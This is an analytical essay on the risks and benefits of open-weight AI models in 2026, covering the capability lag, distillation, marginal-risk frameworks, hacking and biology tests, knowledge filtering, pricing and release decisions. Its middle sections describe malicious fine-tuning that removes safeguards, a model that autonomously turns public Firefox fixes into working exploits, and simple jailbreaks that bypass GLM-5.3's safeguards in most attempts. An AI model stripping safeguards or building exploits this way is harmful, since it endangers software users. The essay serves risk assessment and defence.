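K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights. Even at only half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, and a top consumer graphics card holds about 32. It would take 44 such cards just to load the model, so most users rent computers or pay a hosting company.

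The lag is longer for people who want to run a model at home. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. It is unclear whether that still holds. Google published a suitable model, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, in April 2026, but Epoch AI's May data included no ECI score for it. The largest open-weight models have nearly tripled in size since Kimi K2, which had a trillion parameters in July 2025. A government or a well-funded gang can run the newest models, while someone hiding from the authorities may have to use one that is about a year old.

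### How open developers keep up

Open developers stay this close with far less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.AI, combined. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the ECI less than six months after GPT-5's release. It used roughly an eleventh of the training computation, though Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5's computation speculative.

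*Distillation* saves computation by training a model on a stronger model's outputs, so that the student learns from finished answers instead of finding good ones by trial and error. The student needs relatively few answers. About 4 billion tokens, or word fragments, were enough to pass on much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

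Distilled models can still perform worse than the model they learn from. R1 answered 71.5% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, while a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 62.1% and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 33.8%. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the tenfold disadvantage in computing power severalfold but does not remove it.

How much K3 owes to distillation is disputed. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder suggests that K3's poor hacking results fit the accusation. Distillation could explain those results, because a model can't learn much about writing attack code from the outputs of a model that refuses to write it. But a developer may also limit a model's hacking skills on purpose, as Moonshot says it did with K3.1 Pro before publishing the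 weights (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, says he thinks that distillation clearly contributed to K3 but accounts for nowhere near all of it.

Lambert puts more weight on training environments, which are practice tasks with automatic marking. The leading American developers pay enormous sums for new ones, and the developers behind them buy similar ones later for much less. This works well for programming, where plenty of material is public. He expects open-weight models to struggle more in fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where the data are private.

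### What could lengthen the lag

Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy, and China's own chipmakers are behind. Smuggling and renting chips abroad partly offset these limits. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the lag was unlikely to shrink much over the next two or three years and might grow, especially if the leaders use their extra chips to run AI systems that speed up their own research.

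Developers can also widen the gap suddenly by withholding a model's weights. Meta used to release its best models openly, but in April 2026 it kept the weights of Muse Spark private. That model scored 155.1 on the ECI. The best open-weight model that month was Kimi K2.6, nearly 8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the gap would have been about 4 points. Alibaba, another major publisher of open-weight models, has also kept some of its strongest models closed. If Moonshot and Z.AI did the same, the effect would be larger, because their open-weight models are now the strongest.

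Delays by the leading developers should shorten the lag. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. If every closed developer did the same and open developers carried on, the lag would shrink by at most six weeks. But Anthropic acted alone, and whichever company is ahead sets the frontier. GPT-6.2 Astra was already level with Fable 5.2, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic is also continuing its smaller-scale research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

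Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Because the company is holding back finished models rather than delaying their training, open-weight models get closer to the public frontier while its private lead stays the same or grows. The pause may also slow other developers, because they can't distil the outputs of unreleased models.

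### Near-frontier or trailing?

Open-weight models released in the spring of 2026 were trailing releases by the definition used here. They were clearly behind the frontier at release, since the low end of the interval for the average gap is 7 points. Kimi K3 has the best case for being called near-frontier, but only on general tests.

That gap is small enough for price competition. A six-month-old model is good enough for customers who want routine programming done and for most research on how models work. An army trying to find the holes in its software before a better-equipped attacker does needs a smaller gap, and K3's hacking results show that it trails for that purpose.

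People can misuse an open-weight model even if it trails the best closed models. Anyone who can afford the hardware can now run one that matches the hacking skills of a leading closed model from June 2026. If those skills are enough for serious attacks, and defenders have not used the intervening months to prepare, open-weight models already pose a hacking danger while doing little to check whoever has the newest closed model. That would contradict the claim's third premise, that the benefit and the danger fade together. A stronger open-weight model would restore the check, but it would also give defenders less time to prepare than the four to seven months they have now.

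## Tests of what open models add for attackers

An open-weight model that trails the frontier by six months adds to misuse risk only if it lets attackers do something that closed models and older tools do not. Researchers have been trying to measure that difference since early 2024, when the best open-weight models were far weaker than today's.

### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divide the assessment into six steps:

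1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Estimate how much of this harm happens without open-weight models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm in spite of those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could build new defences against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

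Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies that found language models did not give people significantly more access to the information needed for a biological attack than the internet did. Information may also not be the main obstacle for an attacker.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, such as phishing, disinformation or biological weapons, against these steps. Six were incomplete, so none of those six could show by itself that open models had increased the danger. The gaps did not make the studies wrong or show that the danger was low.

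They also assessed two risks themselves. They rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low because they knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open-weight model this way, attackers already had automatic tools, and defenders could use the same models. They rated the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people as considerable because users had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular people, and the victims had suffered harm.

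Models well behind the frontier are enough for this second kind of misuse. A harasser needs only a convincing picture, and many image models run on a phone or a laptop, so withholding a newer model would not protect anyone.

Hacking and biological attacks could do far more damage, but they require a more capable model. Kapoor and colleagues made clear that the low rating for hacking assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The 2026 tests called all of these assumptions into question.

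Kapoor and colleagues say that the framework also offers no way to weigh risks against benefits and leaves out what people lose when a developer withholds a model. A release could add a little misuse risk and do a great deal to limit the concentration of power, but the six steps would cover only the risk.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI used a marginal-risk comparison to decide whether to publish gpt-oss in August 2025. Because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it, OpenAI's researchers retrained it themselves to make it as dangerous as they could, a method they call *malicious fine-tuning* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

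For biology, they gave the model a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, rewarding good answers. For hacking, they trained it as an agent on *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They then compared the altered model with other open and closed models.

In both fields, gpt-oss scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already released and had rated below its "High" danger threshold. It may have slightly advanced what open-weight models could do in biology, but not substantially. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did comparably well even on the troubleshooting test where gpt-oss nearly matched OpenAI's best closed model.

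This design is useful because it tests the model attackers could make from the published one. A test of the published version would mostly have measured its refusals, which downloaders soon removed. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) counts hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards. But the study measured the worst that OpenAI's staff could achieve with the methods of 2025, and someone may find better methods while the weights are still in circulation. Tests on a computer also leave out the laboratory work that a biological attack requires.

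Özcan and colleagues have a different objection. OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss was substantially more dangerous than existing models, a comparison that Özcan and colleagues call a moving target. OpenAI also applied its own standards without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

### Small increases that add up

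The moving target is one example of how small, acceptable increases in risk can add up to a large one, a problem that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) raises.

Some invented numbers show how quickly this can happen. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1%, and each new open-weight model raises that chance by a tenth of its current level. The first release raises it to 1.1%, which may seem tolerable. After twelve releases it is 3.1%, although no single release added more than 0.3 percentage points.

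Measuring every model against a fixed date, such as January 2024, would show the increase, but it would make the twelfth developer appear responsible for an extra 2.1 points when refusing to publish would have prevented only 0.3. Marginal risk is the right measure of what one developer's decision changes. Deciding when the whole field should stop publishing requires a limit on total risk, which is close to Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to choose a policy for everyone.

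Tse and colleagues take a step in this direction. Their framework sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" that give early warning. The red lines stay fixed even if a competitor releases a more dangerous model. The framework also calls for extra precautions at a lower level of ability for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a company that hosts its model can still stop some misuse after release. Z.AI, which helped write the framework, also released the model used in the most striking hacking test of 2026.

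### From a published repair to a working attack

Developers of the Firefox web browser publish the fix for a security flaw some time before users receive the update. Anyone who reads the fix during this *patch gap* can work out the flaw and attack people whose browsers still have it. Until recently, doing so took a lot of time and expertise, so few attackers tried.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do the work by itself. The model had up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. It had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything.

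GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. The model diagnosed its own crashes and abandoned approaches that failed. For the most recent versions, it also needed an unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release.

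The $1,000 figure is the price of one more attack for somebody who already has the set-up. Ament and colleagues wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but they spent over $100,000 on preliminary tests and on building a realistic practice environment. A newcomer might not need to spend as much, and the preparation is a one-off cost. Even at the full $100,000, a gang that carried out a hundred attacks would pay an average of $2,000 per attack.

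*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* recommends that testers specify an attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time in advance. The Firefox test represents a group with little hacking skill but a fair amount of money and engineering ability. It is weaker evidence of what a lone amateur could do.

The same approach failed against Google's Chrome browser, on which Ament and colleagues also spent around $100,000. They warn that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Closed models had shown similar skills earlier. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 Firefox repairs, and the model turned eight of them into working attacks. It also built eight full attacks from 21 repairs to Microsoft Windows, whose source code is not public. These results can't be compared with GLM-5.3's six out of six, because Anthropic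 counted single repairs, while Ament and colleagues counted whole releases, from which an attacker can choose the most useful repair.

Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 through companies that host it, including Z.AI, and none of them blocked the work, which the researchers described as a security exercise. A closed model with equally weak safeguards would have been just as useful to them. But its developer could have tightened those safeguards the next day, whereas a user whom Z.AI blocks can run GLM-5.3 elsewhere because its weights are open.

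Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks, depending on the technique, but never worked against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic sells Claude, so it benefits from this comparison, but the result matches Ament and colleagues' experience. GLM-5.3 added a great deal for attackers without access to an unguarded closed model, even though it was six to seven months behind.

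### Particular skills and the general gap

A model's overall ability is a poor guide to its hacking skills. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it appeared in June, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was far behind at building attacks. On a test that gives credit for each stage of an attack on Chrome's web-page software, it scored 21%, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview and 41% for GPT-5.5.

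Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 only two months later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.AI had trained the model specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to Z.AI, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

By contrast, Kimi K3, released between the two, was weak at hacking despite its strong general results. It scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The danger from a release therefore depends heavily on what its developer trained it to do, and being close to the top models in general ability does not by itself make it a hacking threat.

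GLM-5.3 still fails at most long attacks. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

Open models' low prices partly make up for their unreliability. The UK institute AISI compared the costs of open and closed models, using the prices their developers advertised in July.

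| What AISI measured | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One long attempt on a simulated network | Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| One long attempt on a simulated network | Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6: $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 |
| One short exercise that both models always solve | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One short exercise that both models always solve | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 |

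An attacker could make 71 long attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. The extra attempts help if the model fails through bad luck, but not if it can't do one of the steps, and V4 Pro didn't get as far through the network as the other models in the table.

AISI's simulated networks were also easier to attack than many real ones. They had no staff defending them, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. The newer simulations on which Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 have stronger security, and neither model completed AISI's hardest one.

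Together, these tests contradict a strict reading of the second premise, that misuse risk peaks with near-frontier releases, because serious hacking risk starts with models at least half a year behind the frontier. The tests are consistent with a weaker reading, that on any given date a near-frontier release will usually be more dangerous than a trailing one with similar training. The failure against Chrome suggests why, since a stronger model can attack more targets.

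### What a head start does for software

Defenders can use a head start to clear a backlog of old flaws. After Mozilla got access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Fasano and colleagues report that participants in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in total.

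Yet GLM-5.3 broke into every version of Firefox that Ament and colleagues tested that autumn, months after Mozilla's clean-up. Programmers keep writing new code and fixing new flaws, and each published fix gives attackers another clue. A head start can help defenders reduce the backlog of flaws, but it doesn't stop new flaws and clues from appearing.

Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to release, then release them quickly. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which may still be too slow when a model can build an attack in less than two days. Secrecy will also offer less protection as AI gets better at reconstructing source code from compiled programs.

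Many organisations cannot update their defences as fast as attackers change tactics. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes two opposing views on how much this matters. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot adapt that quickly.

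Delangue's point is strongest for software like Firefox, where one patch protects about 200 million users. Papadatos is right about hospitals, which must test and install patches written by others on old equipment.

### What the tests show about biology

Tests of open-weight models in biology provide much less evidence about real attacks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions, and in more detail, than American models did, but it did not check whether the answers were correct. The result shows that the model's safeguards are weak, not that it has dangerous knowledge, and someone who downloads the model can remove the safeguards anyway.

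OpenAI's gpt-oss study did measure biological ability, but in 2025. Since then, it has become harder to tell how much even closed models would help attackers. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

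Open-weight models have since overtaken Opus 4.6 on general tests. If their biological ability has kept pace with their general ability, people may already be able to download a model that Anthropic would have the same doubts about. The hacking results cast doubt on this inference, because Kimi K3's general scores were a very misleading guide to its hacking skill. A state programme also has scientists and laboratories, which a small terrorist group usually lacks.

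The same taxonomy quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This limitation matters more in biology than in hacking, because researchers can test whether a model can break into a copy of Firefox, but they cannot ethically let an amateur try to start a pandemic. Instead, they have to test parts of the process, such as answering questions or solving laboratory problems, and guess how the parts would fit together.

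Defending against a new virus is also slower than fixing software. Mozilla can send a repair to every user over the internet, but protecting people against a virus may require a vaccine, factories to make it and clinics to give it. In its July 2026 statement, Anthropic cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid vaccines, to support Amodei's estimate that such protection would take years. Anthropic disputes the claim in Microsoft's open letter that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and proposes testing all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

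Some biological defences could be ready sooner. Özcan and colleagues, like Toner, recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which does not require knowing which virus an attacker will choose. But attackers could order from a company that skips the screening, and screening does not help people who are already infected.

### Different release dates for hacking and biology

A simple calculation shows how much the speed of defence affects the best time to publish. Suppose that a public model would at first cause harm h₀ per month, and that this falls as defenders prepare. After t months it is

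h(t) = h₀ × e^(−t/T)

where T measures how slowly defences improve. Withholding the model costs c per month in lost research, competition and restraint on its developer. It makes sense to wait as long as the harm prevented in the next month is greater than c. The best waiting time is therefore

t* = T × ln(h₀/c)

If h₀ is no greater than c, the developer should publish at once. The table uses invented values.

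| Danger | T | h₀/c | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 3 months | 4 | 4 months |
| Biology, with the same initial harm | 24 months | 4 | 33 months |
| Biology, with ten times the initial harm | 24 months | 40 | 89 months |

If the harm is equal at the start, the wait for biology is eight times as long, only because its defences improve at an eighth of the speed. If the harm is also ten times as large, the wait grows to more than seven years.

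Under the assumption in the earlier worked example, open-weight models can restrain a frontier developer only if they are less than six months behind. A four-month wait for hacking defences would keep that check in place and may still provide most of the safety. A 33-month wait for biological defences would remove the check, so the developer has to choose between safety and keeping it.

Waiting achieves little if another developer publishes an equally dangerous model, as Commey's analysis of substitutes shows. The formula also assumes that defenders use the time and that the harm eventually falls to zero. But because of the patch gap, some harm remains however long the developer waits. If that remaining harm is greater than c, waiting alone will never make the release worthwhile, and the remedy is to deliver updates faster.

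Z.AI's precautions were modest by this standard. Axios reported that Z.AI delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. With the table's values for hacking, two weeks of preparation would reduce the monthly harm by about 14%.

Because the same weights hold both kinds of skill, the slower defence determines when it is safe to publish. If developers could remove only the biological danger, the best delay before publishing in this example would fall from 33 months to four.

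### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The most direct way to do this is to keep the knowledge out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without the documents that a filter had marked as relevant to biological threats.

The filtered models contained much less knowledge about such threats and performed as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to add the missing knowledge, as an attacker would, with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models remained substantially resistant throughout. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few dozen steps.

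This is the best evidence so far that a developer can publish weights and still keep a dangerous ability from many downloaders. An attacker can easily reverse a trained refusal because the knowledge is still in the model. If the knowledge was never there, the attacker has to find the right documents and train the model on them.

However, when the researchers put the missing information into a filtered model's instructions, the model could use it, so somebody who connects the model to a search engine may recover part of what the filter removed. Filtering works best against people who do not know which documents to look for. Kimi K3 also has about 400 times as many parameters as these models, and a model that reasons much better might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

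Filtering also takes the knowledge away from vaccine researchers. *Modular training* is meant to avoid this by confining knowledge of a dangerous subject to a separate part of the model, which the developer can delete before publication. In its July 2026 statement, Anthropic cited its recent research on modular training with the company AE Studio as one of the methods that may make open-weight models safer. It described the approach as promising but said the problem was not yet solved.

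Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested such a separation earlier, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a small model on English Wikipedia, steered what it learned from biology articles into a reserved group of weights, and then set those weights to zero. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after a method that removes knowledge from a finished model. The technique also handled mislabelled articles better than filtering did.

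If this works in large models, a single training run could produce both a complete model and a version without the dangerous part. The developer could share the complete model only with vetted laboratories and publish the other version, which could still be close to the frontier in programming, strategy and most other fields.

Harmful hacking skills are much harder to separate from useful ones, because attackers and defenders need the same skills. A programmer has to find a flaw before repairing it, and often has to show that an attack works before anyone will take it seriously. A model also learns how to find flaws from ordinary programming, so a filter strict enough to prevent this would remove much of what makes the model useful.

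Refusals have the same problem. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that using a closed model to search for flaws is not necessarily misuse, so its developer has to guess what the user intends. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 support this point. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten technical tasks that involved building attacks.

Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills by cutting hacking data before it published the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model might have been more dangerous without the cuts, but it still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulations.

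## What releases since 2025 have changed in practice

Two Chinese open-weight releases came unexpectedly close to the frontier: DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. If the benefit and the danger of openness peak together, both misuse and the limits on leading companies should have grown after each release. This is a rough test because much else changed in the same months, and because misuse is harder to measure than companies' published prices, since attackers hide what they do. No release has yet been tested against an attempt to seize power, so the record covers only milder limits on companies and governments.

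### Two shocks to the market

R1 caused a "market meltdown" because DeepSeek had built a world-class model with far fewer resources than its American rivals, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026). Nvidia's share price fell 17% on 27 January 2025, as investors feared that efficient models would need fewer of its chips. That fear did not last, and by August 2026 Nvidia had doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion (Nolan, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, 2026).

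R1 had a more lasting effect on prices in China, where DeepSeek's competitors have had to take its pricing into account ever since. It may also have influenced OpenAI, which seven months later released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, though the timing does not prove a connection.

Kimi K3 also rattled investors, according to Shepard's *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026). A price war followed. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model for high-volume work, about a week before K3 appeared, and it cut Luna's price by 80% two weeks after K3. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) attributes the cheaper American models to competition for customers who were switching to Chinese ones.

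K3 was not the only cause. Companies that use a lot of AI had been complaining about their bills for months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*. The investor Tunguz (2026) also says that OpenAI had halved its cost of running models. If that saving applied to Luna, it could explain a 50% price cut. Competition more likely explains the further drop from half the original price to a fifth.

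The list prices in the table are from June to August 2026 and come from Axios, Nolan, and *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026).

| Model | Weights | Price of a million tokens of output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $25.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | $3.48 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Open | $0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | $0.28 |

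Open developers can raise prices too. *DeepSeek to Raise Prices as OpenAI Offers Latest Cut Amid Industry Shift* (Lv, 2026) reports that DeepSeek announced higher API prices on the same day in August that OpenAI gave its free users unlimited text chats with Luna. Anyone may host DeepSeek's published models, so its customers can leave, but only if another company can run the models as cheaply.

### Customers and revenue

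Lower prices have not yet drawn many customers away from the leading companies. Nolan cites spending data from the finance company Ramp. Among businesses that pay for AI, the share paying a platform that hosts open-weight models rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July. But in July alone Anthropic's share rose by 1.1 percentage points to 43.5%, and OpenAI's rose slightly to 39.7%. K3 came out in the middle of July, so most of the growth in open-weight hosting probably had other causes. The figures also miss companies that run models on their own machines.

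Customers have been less willing to pay for the very best model. Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses in Ramp's data bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, concludes that businesses will not pay a premium when a cheaper model is good enough. But that cheaper model may well be closed. Opus 5 overtook Fable 5 in business spending soon after its launch, according to *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*.

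OpenAI's revenue is over $40 billion a year, after rising 35% within one quarter, according to the same article. DeepSeek took in $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026, or about $121 million a year at that rate, so OpenAI earned more than 300 times as much. Comparing revenue understates how much people use DeepSeek's models, because someone who downloads the weights pays DeepSeek nothing. Still, the comparison shows that an open developer can put pressure on its competitors' prices while earning very little.

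Some companies have replaced closed models with open-weight ones for particular jobs. Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's open-weight Qwen to review documents, a task it had previously given Claude. The legal technology company Harvey trained K3 further and reported that the result beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal work. Harvey was judging its own product, but its report suggests that a customer with specialist data in a field can turn a trailing general model into a leading one in that field. Lambert had expected open-weight models to struggle in law because the data are private, but Harvey has such data.

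Part of the money goes to other large companies. Moonshot held early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about letting them host K3 if they gave Moonshot up to 30% of the revenue, which would leave the American cloud companies with most of it. Nolan notes that Nvidia has reportedly agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. If the purchase goes through, the leading maker of AI chips will own the main website for downloading open-weight models.

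Cheap open models might also slow the leaders down. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". According to the newsletter Interconnects, he is right because competition lowers the profits that closed developers can reinvest and makes investors less willing to fund them. Interconnects also argues that this probably won't stop OpenAI and Anthropic from becoming two of the world's most valuable companies. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

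### Which developers still publish

Other developers changed their release decisions in opposite directions. Meta followed its closed model Muse Spark with Muse Spark 1.1, also closed, in July 2026 and priced it to attract programmers. Nolan still lists Meta among the recent American publishers of open models, so the company has not given them up entirely. Alibaba had usually kept its largest models for its own cloud service, but days after K3 appeared, it promised to publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters.

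Alibaba's decision fits the formal model by Mladenovic and colleagues, in which developers that are behind have the most reason to publish. Meta's fits less well, since Interconnects ranked Muse Spark 1.1 only sixth among developers' best models that month. Meta may have expected its rivals to gain more from its weights than it would, or it may have wanted the revenue.

Chinese developers may face the same choice once they have more paying customers. Interconnects reports that they first published their models because they needed users, attention and feedback, and that most want to build the best possible AI, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. K3 was so popular that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers for a time.

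Developers can also publish weights but restrict what large companies do with them. According to Alderson, the licence for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 requires any product with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Z.AI went further with GLM-5.3 by requiring hosting companies with more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months to pass its security review before they sell access, Tunguz reports in *The great segmentation*. Such terms might influence a company like Amazon, but they will not stop a criminal who has the files.

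### How long Mythos stayed exclusive

Anthropic did the opposite with Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 it announced that it would not make the model generally available, because Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it.

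In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools. If that means at least 200,000, the programme had reached about one in a thousand. The protection extends beyond the participants, because many of them maintain software that others use. For most of the new partners, Anthropic thought a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

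Selective access gave Anthropic a new kind of influence. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that the two companies now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. Security firms used to compete mainly on staff, data and infrastructure, but now they also need access to the right model.

OpenAI, another closed developer, was the first to catch up with Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics of Anthropic's warnings noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. CAISI found GPT-5.5 weaker at building attacks on Chrome. Still, Anthropic's lead over its nearest competitor had shrunk months before anybody could download a comparable model.

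Open-weight models caught up on the easier skills first. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the analyses that Anthropic had published as examples. Explaining a publicised flaw takes less skill than finding it or building an attack. In June the security company Semgrep found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, at detecting one type of flaw. But Semgrep co-founder Drew Dennison told SC Media that open-weight models had not yet matched Mythos's most consequential abilities.

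Harder skills followed over the summer. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on Irregular's test of long attacks, according to the company's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Closed models began to solve some of its tasks in early 2026, and K3 did so in July. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August. In Z.AI's own tests, it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on well-protected software, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 78% for Mythos 5.

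Z.AI achieved this by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that the company wanted the model to find flaws but had not planned for such a large gain in exploiting them. A developer can therefore make a moderately dangerous model much more dangerous in two months, partly by accident.

| Who could use hacking skills similar to those of Mythos Preview | From |
|---|---|
| About 50 organisations that Anthropic chose | 7 April 2026 |
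| Users of GPT-5.5, for some skills | April 2026 |
| About 150 more organisations that Anthropic chose | June 2026 |
| Anyone who could run GLM-5.3 | 28 August 2026 |

The GLM-5.3 weights appeared 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In early June, Anthropic had predicted that many other AI companies would have models of that class within six to twelve months. At least one company published the weights of such a model in under three months. By then Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5, so the open-weight model matched what Anthropic had in April.

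Z.AI held its weights back for two weeks and publicly gave safety as a reason. It was apparently the first Chinese developer to do so, according to an analyst quoted by Baptista and Chen. It also promised to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, which it can do only on its own service.

### When the US government cut off Fable

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official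 confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

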